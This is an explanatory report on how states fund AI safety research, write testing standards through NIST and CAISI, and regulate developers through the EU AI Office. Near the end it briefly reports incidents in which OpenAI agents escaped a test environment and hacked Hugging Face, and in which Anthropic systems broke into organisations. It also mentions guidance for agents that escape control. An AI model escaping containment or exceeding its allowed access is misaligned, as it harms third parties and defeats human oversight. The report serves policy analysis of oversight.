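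The Alignment Project is bigger and more international. It started with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when it announced its first 60 awards. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, charitable foundations, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and its staff helped applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. Recipients include LawZero, a group of economists around Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict.

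OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This is awkward because AISI also tests OpenAI's models and needs the company's agreement to do so. Independent reviewers limit a company's ability to steer individual awards, but they can't do much about the risk that AISI becomes reluctant to annoy a donor.

### The case for paying outsiders

The economic argument for grants is that companies will do less safety research than society needs, because a company that pays for a safety finding bears the whole cost while its competitors and the public share the benefit. AISI tries to fund the missing research by requiring Challenge Fund applicants to propose work that would not happen without the grant.

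The number of applications is only weak evidence for the argument, because applying takes little effort and many proposals were probably poor. The shortlists are better evidence, though they depend partly on how much money a funder expects to have. Reviewers sent 82 systemic proposals to the expert panel and AISI could fund only 20, which suggests that good ideas outnumbered grants. In the Alignment Project, 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals received funding, so the shortage there looks smaller.

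Some subjects are also likely to be more undersupplied than others. Developers have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and some of them pay into the Alignment Project. They have much less reason to find out whether judges can recognise fake evidence. The argument for public money is strongest for the second kind of research, which is the kind Canada began with.

Grants also give a state body access to university researchers. CIFAR (2026) counted 143 researchers at Canadian universities whom its AI Chairs program supports. Most of them would probably not leave a professorship for a job in a ministry, but a grant can turn part of their time to safety. Three of the four leaders of Canada's alignment projects hold one of these chairs. Grants are less useful for getting skills that universities lack. People who have built the largest models mostly learned to do so inside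 companies, and AISI hired some of them.

Advocates can also point out that a testing team is less useful in a country without frontier developers, because foreign companies may refuse to cooperate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, written before Canada had settled the institute's design, noted that AISI's voluntary approach had won little cooperation. Its author, Sarah Rosa, suggested incentives for companies and possibly a legal power to demand access, and did not conclude that Canada should avoid testing.

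AISI's failure to get Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 makes the worry more serious. But a country without frontier developers can still test open-weight models and products on sale, and it has reason to because its citizens use them. The argument may not fit Canada, which its government counts among the few countries with a frontier model company. The government's decision in 2026 to pay for evaluations suggests that it no longer thinks grants are enough.

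### Speed, access and judgement

Critics of grants complain first that they are slow, and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) timetable for its Challenge Fund supports this. AISI allowed up to 12 weeks to shortlist applicants, four to six weeks for them to write a full application, another 12 to decide, and four more to start work after both sides had signed an agreement. That is up to 34 weeks, not counting the time it takes to sign. A Contracts Finder notice (2025) fits this estimate, with applications closing on 1 August 2025 and a contract date of 1 April 2026. If models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, they roughly triple during such a wait.

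CIFAR was quicker with its smaller grants. It closed its 2025 call in mid-November and wanted projects to start by the end of March. Speed matters more for measurements of what today's models can do, which lose value within months, than for better methods of estimating rare failures, which stay useful for longer.

Grants can be unreliable as well. When AISI announced its first alignment awards, it promised a new round for the summer of 2026. It later told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't easily build a research group on such uncertain funding, particularly when many grants last only a year. The Challenge Fund normally pays at the end of a project, once AISI has approved the final report, which is hard on a small non-profit without savings.

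Access to unreleased models is a more serious limitation. The Alignment Project can give researchers computing time and credits for using models over the internet. Those credits help with models that a developer already offers to customers, but none of the three British schemes promises grantees a model before release. Funding also limits what grantees can do. CIFAR's 2025 call capped computing at 20% of a project's cost, or C$14,000 a year for the largest grant, which is enough to put many questions to an existing model but far too little to train a large one.

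Outsiders can still do useful work within these limits. The Vector Institute in Toronto used CIFAR's program to compare the reliability of 11 leading models. But if someone outside government invents a better test, only people with early access can run it on an unreleased model. AISI told Challenge Fund applicants that it might use their research in its testing. Canada has had few people in a position to use outside research this way.

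The remaining objection is that a state can pay for years of good research and still be unable to judge an AI system itself. The expected results of the CIFAR agreement include new knowledge, collaboration, skilled researchers who stay in Canada and information for policymakers, but none of these requires anyone in government to be able to check a developer's claims. CIFAR's reviewers also choose the projects, so officials don't get practice telling strong proposals from weak ones.

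AISI's method avoids some of this because its staff have to understand the science to work on proposals with applicants and advise some of the researchers afterwards. This work takes time they could spend on tests. Canada's design protects the choice of projects from ministers. A funder that wants both benefits has to keep its own team of scientists.

### What the money has produced

There is little evidence on the results of these grants. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that CIFAR had spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects involving more than 55 experts, but those figures measure activity. The article also describes work on the risks of companion chatbots and a tool, still in development, to help civil society groups detect disinformation. The closest thing to a finished result it describes is the Vector Institute's comparison of models. CIFAR's first one-year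 grants date from June 2025, so most of their findings could not have appeared before the middle of 2026.

The British evidence has similar gaps. When AISI announced the 20 systemic projects, it predicted that they would produce "crucial insights" within a year, and the 60 alignment projects have had less than a year to produce anything. These accounts also come from the organisations that awarded the money, and they include no assessment of what would have happened without it.

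AISI knows which 41 shortlisted proposals did not receive alignment grants, so it could fairly easily check how many went ahead with other money. If most did, the undersupply argument would look much weaker, at least for alignment.

The laboratory's results are easier to trace because AISI publishes them and uses them itself. For example, its finding about token budgets changed how it interprets its own test scores. That shows the research is useful to AISI, but it is much harder to tell whether the research has led developers to build safer models.

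## Writing standards and guidance

A research finding makes AI safer only if someone who builds or buys AI acts on it. A state body without legal powers can make this more likely by turning the finding into written methods that companies, customers and other governments can use. Almost all of these documents are called "standards", although some are scientific papers and others can affect the outcome of a lawsuit.

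### From measurement to law

Measurement science is the study of how to measure something and how far to trust the result. NIST, the American standards agency that contains CAISI, published an example in February 2026, a report on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) numbered AI 800-3. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on those particular questions, from generalized accuracy, an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions.

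Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and would get the same ones right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If the questions are a random sample of all similar questions someone could ask, its generalized accuracy is also about 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A hospital choosing a model needs the second figure because it cares about how the model will do on new questions.

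NIST recommends a statistical tool called the generalized linear mixed model, which can treat the chance of a right answer as depending on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. NIST tested it on 22 frontier AI models and three common benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method works only if the evaluator specifies the statistical model correctly.

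Guidance is advice on good practice. An agency can publish and revise it on its own authority, and nobody has to follow it.

A voluntary technical standard needs wider agreement. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publish these standards after a committee agrees on the text. Companies follow them by choice, often because their customers ask them to.

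Laws and contracts can give a standard different amounts of legal force. A law can require companies to comply, or it can make it easier for those that comply to defend themselves in court. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 takes the second approach. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The EU similarly lets developers of general-purpose models use a Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act.

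By these definitions CAISI mostly writes guidance and contributes to measurement science, despite the word "standards" in its name.

### How NIST drafts

NIST has no power to compel companies, so it relies on its technical reputation and on a public drafting process in which industry participates heavily. It typically publishes a concept paper or a request for information, holds workshops, releases a draft, takes comments for a set period and revises the text.

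In the US, private organisations run most of the process that produces formal standards, and NIST contributes expertise. Since March 2025, NIST has been trying out a larger role in a pilot project called Zero Drafts. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), NIST releases a concept paper, uses the responses to write a first draft, and revises it after further rounds of comment. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation as a proposal.

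NIST first offered four topics and picked two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. It chose them from outside suggestions and adjusted them to limit overlap with existing standards projects. The pilot is meant to speed up the work and include people who would never join a standards committee. But NIST loses control of the draft once it submits it, and the committee can then rewrite as much as its members agree to.

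### CAISI's guidance on tests and agents

CAISI's main document on testing is AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that it released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices come partly from CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations. The draft covers the stages of an evaluation in order, from defining an objective and choosing a benchmark to running the test, then analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, at companies that use AI and at outside evaluators, but hoped it would also help people who read test reports when deciding what to buy.

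CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three strands of work. NIST organises technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. It works with developers on open protocols, the shared rules that let agents from different companies work together. It also does research on security and on how agents can prove their identity. The stated goals include wide adoption of agents and "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the initiative is industrial policy as well as safety work.

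Work on agent identity has gone furthest. If an agent borrows an employee's password, the company may not be able to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent deleted a file. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 and received more than 600 responses. In October it published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and limited, temporary access that its owner can revoke. Its actions should be recorded in a log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide, and is passing what it learns to standards organisations.

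The table shows the stage each main NIST document had reached by late November 2026. NIST calls AI "super intelligence" in its recent titles because of the September executive order.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-2 | Running and reporting automated benchmarks | First draft January 2026, comments closed 31 March |
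| Zero draft on testing | General framework for testing and evaluation | Outline published 2025 |
| Agent identity | Identity and access for AI agents | Ten principles October 2026, practice guide planned |
| SP 2400-102 | Terms for attacks on AI systems and defences against them | Draft November 2026, comments until 18 December |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First draft 24 November 2026, comments until 22 February 2027 |

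The last draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), extends CAISI's guidance to the expensive studies that measure how much a model helps people do something. The terminology draft matters because committees waste time when members use one word for two kinds of attack. NIST (2026) hopes that a common vocabulary will inform later standards and practice guides.

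### Japan's two guides

Japan's institute started with two voluntary guides for companies, both published in September 2024. One, on evaluating AI safety, lists ten perspectives for checking a system built on a large language model, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. The other is on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an opponent would to find its weaknesses. It covers the whole exercise, from forming a team and planning attacks to reporting the results and fixing the problems.

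The ten perspectives are much broader than the national security risks that dominate CAISI's testing. They are also less exact than AI 800-2, which is mainly about getting a number that others can check. A company can work through all ten and still produce results that nobody can compare with a competitor's. Writing guides like Japan's doesn't require early access to frontier models or a large laboratory, which suits an institute that planned to do no research and development of its own.

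### Following one test method toward the law

Benchmark testing is a good case for finding out whether a state body's methods can become legal duties, because CAISI has worked on it longest.

CAISI ran evaluations, learned which practices gave reliable results, and turned these into draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guidance soon had some influence abroad. In July, the international network of institutes had its own guide, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which refers evaluators to AI 800-2 for problems specific to testing agents.

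The next stage would be a standard from a body such as ISO, but the guidance has not yet reached it. The closest document is NIST's zero draft on testing, which NIST intends to submit as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard. In slides it presented in 2026, NIST still described the pilot as producing its two documents. The zero draft will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific methods, so even if a committee adopted all of it, the practical advice in AI 800-2 would still need a separate process to become part of a standard.

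The last stage is a legal duty, which could come about in three ways:

- Procurement. A government can write a test method into its contracts. CAISI has a partnership with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to develop approaches to evaluating AI systems, as Edwards reported. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 also wanted stronger contract terms on reporting incidents and on vendors' responsibilities, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Neither is yet a contract clause that requires a particular test.
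- Statute. The Texas law refers to a NIST document, but that document is about managing risk and doesn't prescribe a benchmark method.
- Reasonable care. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful company would have done, and a published standard can be evidence of that without settling the matter. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, predicted that a non-binding NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. That is a forecast by lawyers, and not a ruling.

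Some of NIST's cybersecurity guidance has become binding through contracts. In 2015 the agency published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. A clause in US defence contracts then required contractors to implement it by the end of 2017. This took about two and a half years, and no committee had to turn the guidance into a consensus standard first, because the US government was a very large customer and insisted on it.

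The US government could require AI test methods in the same way, through its contracts. The requirement would apply only to companies that want the contract, and a developer could refuse the terms and still sell to everyone else. The government would probably have more influence over developers that compete for its business than over those that release their models for free.

### Influence without a law

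Supporters of the standards model argue that it lets a state influence companies before its legislature agrees on a law, or even if it never does. Araujo and colleagues expected the institutes' experts and money to make standard-setting better and faster. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that institutes are unusually well placed for this work because they have technical staff, government authority, a mandate to work with other countries, and the ability to bring together their national AI communities.

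It is harder to show that voluntary documents change what developers do. The companies most likely to follow AI 800-2 already test carefully, and they may have supplied some of its practices. A careless company has little reason to read it unless a customer, insurer or court might ask about it later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to engage early with the agent initiative, before the resulting standards influence procurement rules and supervisors. This advice suggests that voluntary documents are influential partly because they might later gain legal force.

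Supporters also claim that a standards body has the advantage of industry's trust. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the zero-draft process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce as thoughtful and inclusive. Trust is useful because companies have information about their models that NIST needs. But the Chamber was praising voluntary standards, and its members may be less welcoming if courts start using those standards against them. A standards body could therefore lose some of industry's goodwill as it becomes more influential.

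### Is the science ready?

NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". AISI found that cyber scores keep rising with the token budget, so an early standard that fixed a small budget for all cyber tests could make newer models look less dangerous than they are.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers sent CAISI their recent findings on agent reliability, which they considered directly relevant to the draft. Reliability matters because an agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts may do something harmful in the other two, and an average score doesn't show what it did. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps test questions hidden from the models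 so that the questions don't leak into training data, but it is starting with models that handle images and text.

These problems are mostly arguments against standards that fix a particular test or pass mark. A standard could instead require evaluators to report the model version, the token budget, the number of attempts and the uncertainty of the score. Those requirements would remain useful when the tests change, and would let readers see when two scores came from different conditions. The science is probably mature enough to support reporting standards, but not a standard for deciding when a frontier model is safe.

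### Is consensus too slow?

ISO estimates that a standard takes roughly three years to go from first proposal to publication. European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support the AI Act. Frontier models can go through several generations in three years, so a standard about a particular capability could be out of date when it is published.

Guidance is quicker because an agency doesn't need every participant to agree. In October 2026, five months after NIST's workshop on AI incidents, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents escape control during training or testing. NIST will take longer to add the workshop's wider lessons to its main incident guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency still plans to update that guidance.

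The zero drafts may shorten the drafting stage, but the first began in 2025 and it is too early to tell. They can't do much to shorten the time a committee needs to settle disagreements between companies or countries. That time is partly what makes a consensus standard valuable, because companies are more likely to follow a text they have argued over and accepted. A government that needs an answer within months is better off issuing guidance, and can later propose the parts that last as a standard.

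### Who writes the drafts?

Large companies have an advantage in standards work because they can pay an engineer to attend committee meetings for years, which a small charity usually can't do. The early stages of NIST's process are much cheaper to join. CAISI accepted comments on AI 800-2 by email in any form, and some came from outside industry. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups welcomed the framework and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

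The number and variety of comments don't show whose comments changed the text. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback on AI 800-2, although people may be able to obtain it through public disclosure rules. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare the comments with the final document, which would be the best way to test the claim that big companies dominate. Developers also have some influence before the comments arrive, because CAISI depends on them for its experience of frontier models. This dependence is hard to avoid, since few others know how such models behave.

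The US may go further and let companies write the standards themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported in October that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could use the developers' knowledge and might move faster than ISO. However, the developers would also decide how strictly to judge their own products, and CAISI's drafts would have influence only if the developers chose to use them.

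### Comparing results across countries

If two countries test the same model in different ways, neither can rely on the other's result, and a developer may have to pass both tests. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at the University of Oxford's Martin School. Participants discussed standards development as a possible role for AI safety institutes, and an international network to coordinate the institutes' work.

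Fort proposed three ways for institutes to contribute to international standards. The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024 could work together, the US and other signatories could work with China, or the process could be open to every country. She argued that governments could pursue all three at once, with the institutes keeping the results consistent.

Cooperation among like-minded governments has advanced most. The institutes' network is now called the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a name that leaves out the word "safety". Its July 2026 guide is a step toward comparable results, but Singapore AISI limits it to running existing tests. It excludes building new evaluations, interpreting results, attacking a model's safeguards, and the special problems of testing agents. So the network has common practice for the easier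 part of the work, and two institutes could follow the guide and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Cooperation with China was still a goal in October 2026, when Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations listed US-China dialogue among his priorities for the White House's new AI task force, according to Daws. American aims have also changed since Fort wrote. NIST wants the US to maintain its leadership on agents in international standards bodies, and CAISI's mandate includes guarding American companies against foreign regulation. Other governments may still adopt CAISI's methods because they are good, as Singapore's reference to AI 800-2 suggests, but they have more reason than in 2024 to check whose interests a proposed standard would serve.

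## Regulating developers by law

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any law. A regulator needs three powers to take that choice away. It must be able to require things of companies, such as documents or safety measures, check for itself what they have done, and penalise those that refuse or mislead it. An agency that can demand documents but can't penalise anyone relies on goodwill, much as AISI does.

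A law can create a body without making it a regulator. Congress set up NIST by statute, but NIST cannot make a developer hand over a model. South Korea's AI law provides for a safety institute but leaves fines to a ministry. A British statute could make AISI harder to abolish without giving it any power over companies. The quickest way to tell whether a body is a regulator is to check what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. Anthropic broke no British law when it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the model to AISI.

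The EU AI Office passes this check. The Members' Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the European Parliament, says the Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Office is part of the European Commission, so its staff investigate and the Commission makes the most serious decisions, including fines. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Christoph (2026) argued in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement avoids a problem with the EU's data protection law, which 27 countries enforce with uneven resources and inconsistent results.

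### Who has to comply

The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. According to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, developers anywhere in the world fall under the rules if they place such a model on the EU market, including as part of their own product. The institute thinks the rules probably also apply when a developer sells a model only outside the EU and a customer then brings it in as part of a product, but no authority has confirmed this reading.

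A stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion of these steps a second, would take about 12 days to do this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

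Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training ends, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold while older models that no longer worry anyone stay above it. The Act partly addresses the first problem by letting a scientific panel of outside experts alert the Office to a model that belongs in the stricter tier.

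A developer's duties depend on the tier and on whether it releases the model under a free and open-source licence.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
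| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

The last row covers a wide range of harms. The European Commission's July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

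### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act states its duties in general terms. It requires developers to assess systemic risks, for example, but does not specify which tests to run. The Code of Practice gives more detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted the Code, while the Office consulted developers and other interested groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed.

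Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories get lighter supervision and a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow the Code and will trust them more. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to explain their own methods in more detail. The Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. If it fines a company, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

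Under this arrangement, the Office may pay least attention to the companies that build the most capable models, since most of them have signed. The Future of Life Institute argues that this makes complaints and warnings from others more important. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build on a model can lodge complaints about its developer. The scientific panel can issue a formal alert by majority vote, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

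### From a request to a fine

The Office's powers increase in severity, starting with requests for information. The Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines.

If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Either way, the Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Act does not require routine state testing before release, and developers don't need the Office's approval to launch a model.

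Once the Office begins an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand the model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers did. This is useful because a developer that saw the test questions could prepare its next model for them.

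According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to take measures to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding and close the matter. If there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market even before opening formal proceedings.

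The Commission can enforce all of these powers with fines. Its *Article 101* page sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, and Christoph estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure, but it must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

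Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access. Article 101 of the EU AI Act contains no such limit. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the lower figures appear in the Act's penalties for providers of other AI systems.

A company facing a fine can see the evidence in the Commission's file, with some limits to protect other companies' secrets, and has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. If the Commission imposes the fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

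### The first four months

Before its powers began, the European Commission wrote on its AI Act help site that informal talks with developers would remain its first choice, and that it might use the powers where talks were not enough. It sent its first formal requests within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

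The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering was optional. Under the Act's rules for some other AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, though they risk a fine if they give a misleading answer. Developers of general-purpose models must answer, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine them for failing to comply.

The first of two sets of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models had received requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security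 Requests* (2026), she said others were left out because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The summer's accidents included Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations and an incident disclosed by OpenAI, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked to these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising the Euronews article, added that the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

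In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests, which are the mildest of its powers, and was assessing the replies.

The cases may depend on whether the Act applied to the escaped agents. Lawyers disagree about its scope, and some argue that it covers only models already on the market (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents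 showed a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The official's reading stretches the text, because the Act refers to a developer placing a model on the market, and nobody was selling the escaped agents. The Commission could argue more convincingly that some duties begin before release, since a developer must notify the Commission on learning that a model will cross the threshold. But notifying it is a much smaller duty than keeping a test under control. Governments drafting their own laws could avoid this doubt by applying the safety duties to development and internal use as well as to sales.

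### Staff, scientists and contractors

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament before the powers began, and Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues compared this unit, known as A3, to a safety institute. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff.

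The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The safety unit has about a quarter of that number, although other units do some of the supervision. The Office also has more to do than in 2024, because recent amendments to the Act put it in charge of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, and of those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

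Recruitment was slow from the start. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist 104 days after its launch. After 81 days, the UK's taskforce had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies. The Commission announced the Office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, only in July 2026.

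The Office also draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, which first met shortly before enforcement began. The panel can raise alerts, and its members can carry out evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps the Commission directorate that contains the Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

For other evaluations, the Commission can hire contractors through an open call, a standing list of approved experts, or the EU's ordinary purchasing procedures. It must consider whether a contractor shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer being evaluated can object to a contractor only by arguing that it fails the legal criteria. The independence rules make sense, but they could exclude many of the best candidates, because much of the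 expertise comes from developers.

The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026) in the German trade publication etailment. It was still working on them in September, more than a month after it gained the power to demand access.

### What the powers are worth

The first argument for a regulator is that it has a legal right to access models. The *AI Safety Institutes* essay contrasted the EU's legal guarantees with the voluntary access that other institutes had to negotiate. But the EU's right depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. Mythos 5.1 was apparently not available outside the US, so the Office would have had little basis for demanding access. A developer could also delay its European launch to avoid European testers, either by choice or because its own government told it to. The right is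 therefore most useful for products that companies already sell to many Europeans.

A regulator can also apply the same rules to every company, whereas in a voluntary system careful companies take on the burden of cooperating and careless ones can stay out. The best evidence for this argument is the requests to the 30 or so companies that had not published training summaries, because those companies had not responded to informal contact. It is not yet clear whether they will comply. The rules are also not entirely uniform. Signatories of the Code get lighter supervision, and most open-source models have fewer duties, though those with systemic risk have the full set.

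Finally, a regulator can impose consequences. It is too early to judge how well this works under the AI Act, so supporters rely on experience with other EU laws. Within months of gaining powers over very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission act, though he doesn't measure the change. The Commission does fine large American companies under other laws. In July 2026 it ordered Google to pay a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

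Withdrawing a model is the Commission's most severe measure and may be the hardest to use, because European companies that had built products on a popular model would suffer along with its developer. Fines and binding commitments are therefore more credible threats, except when a model is clearly dangerous.

### Delay, politics and thin resources

Regulation is slow. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the escapes in July 2026, and the Commission was still deciding in December whether to open proceedings. Some of this delay protects companies, which should be able to see and answer the evidence against them. The power to order emergency measures could shorten the delay in a crisis, but only if the Office already knows enough about the model to find initial evidence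 of a breach.

Political pressure is harder to measure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal proceedings could escalate tensions with the US. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so a fine on an American developer could become part of a wider dispute. If a case were then delayed, an outsider could not easily tell whether the reasons were legal or political.

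Industry can also apply pressure when legislators write or amend the rules. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But it kept the original date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Office sent its first requests within the month. So far, pressure has not stopped the Office from using its basic powers.

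The most serious weakness is the gap between the Commission's powers and its capacity to use them. It can demand a model's weights, but it then needs a safe place to keep them and people who can design, run and interpret the tests. Running its own tests would also risk an incident like AISI's in July 2026.

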